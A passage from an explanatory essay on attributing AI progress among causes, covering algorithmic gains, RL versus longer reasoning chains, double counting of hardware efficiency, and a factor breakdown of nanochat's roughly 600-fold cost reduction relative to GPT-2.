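In this example, nobody improved the algorithm after 2018. But a method that compares the Transformer with the LSTM at 2025's scale would find an extra tenfold gain from algorithms, equal to growth of about 39% a year for seven years. A forecaster who expected that rate to continue would be relying on discoveries that hadn't happened. The post estimates that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm together gave a gain of perhaps tenfold between 2018 and early 2026.

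The size of the interaction is uncertain too. Gundlach's experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, so applying their results to 2025 models means extrapolating by several orders of magnitude. If RL also helps larger models more, a multiple measured on a 7-billion-parameter model will be too low for a commercial one. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in distillation, where larger students gained more from the same traces.

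The post also describes a way of counting one improvement twice. Suppose a company's training runs use 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilization to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. They can fairly say that they made training 1.5 times as efficient, but multiplying that by the growth in chips overstates the total, because the growth figure already assumes that the new chips work as well as the old ones. As in the table for RL and length, each number is right under its own convention, and the error comes from combining them.

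Accounting of this kind works best when the factors multiply. In the post's main example, nanochat, a program for training small models, matched OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000, which is roughly 600 times cheaper. The author suggests a plausible breakdown into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code tuned to the hardware and 8 from better training text. On a logarithmic scale, those are shares of 28%, 25%, 14% and 33%. The shares are the same in any order only if each factor doesn't depend on the others, so better text, for example, must be worth a factor of 8 with both the old algorithm and the new one. The author doesn't test the factors separately.

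### When a split has a definite answer

A percentage split between RL and longer reasoning has a definite meaning only if someone can set each cause without changing the other. Jones could do this in Hex, where he chose the number of search nodes for any agent at any stage of training. OpenAI's chart of accuracy against RL compute may not meet this condition, because the reasoning chains may have grown longer as RL compute increased.

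All four corner scores must also be defined. A corner may be missing because nobody has published it, such as R1-0528's score at R1's average length, and a new test would solve that. It may also be missing because nobody knows how to produce it, such as Claude 3.5's score if it could reason usefully for thirty times as long. The worst case is a corner with several reasonable values. For example, Ren and colleagues' largest student scored 25.7% and 66.0% on AIME at different points in its training. More measurements can't settle which score to use, because the choice depends on how much learned skill we allow the "base model" to have.

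The split needs a unit and a reason for choosing that unit. If the causes add in that unit, the order in which they are credited doesn't matter, and the four scores give a single split. If an interaction remains, the split also needs a stated order or a rule such as Shapley's, and a decision on whether extra length caused by RL counts as RL's contribution or as length's.

A reader with all four scores can calculate the split under any of these conventions. A single percentage, such as 82% for length, can't be converted from one convention to another without the missing score.
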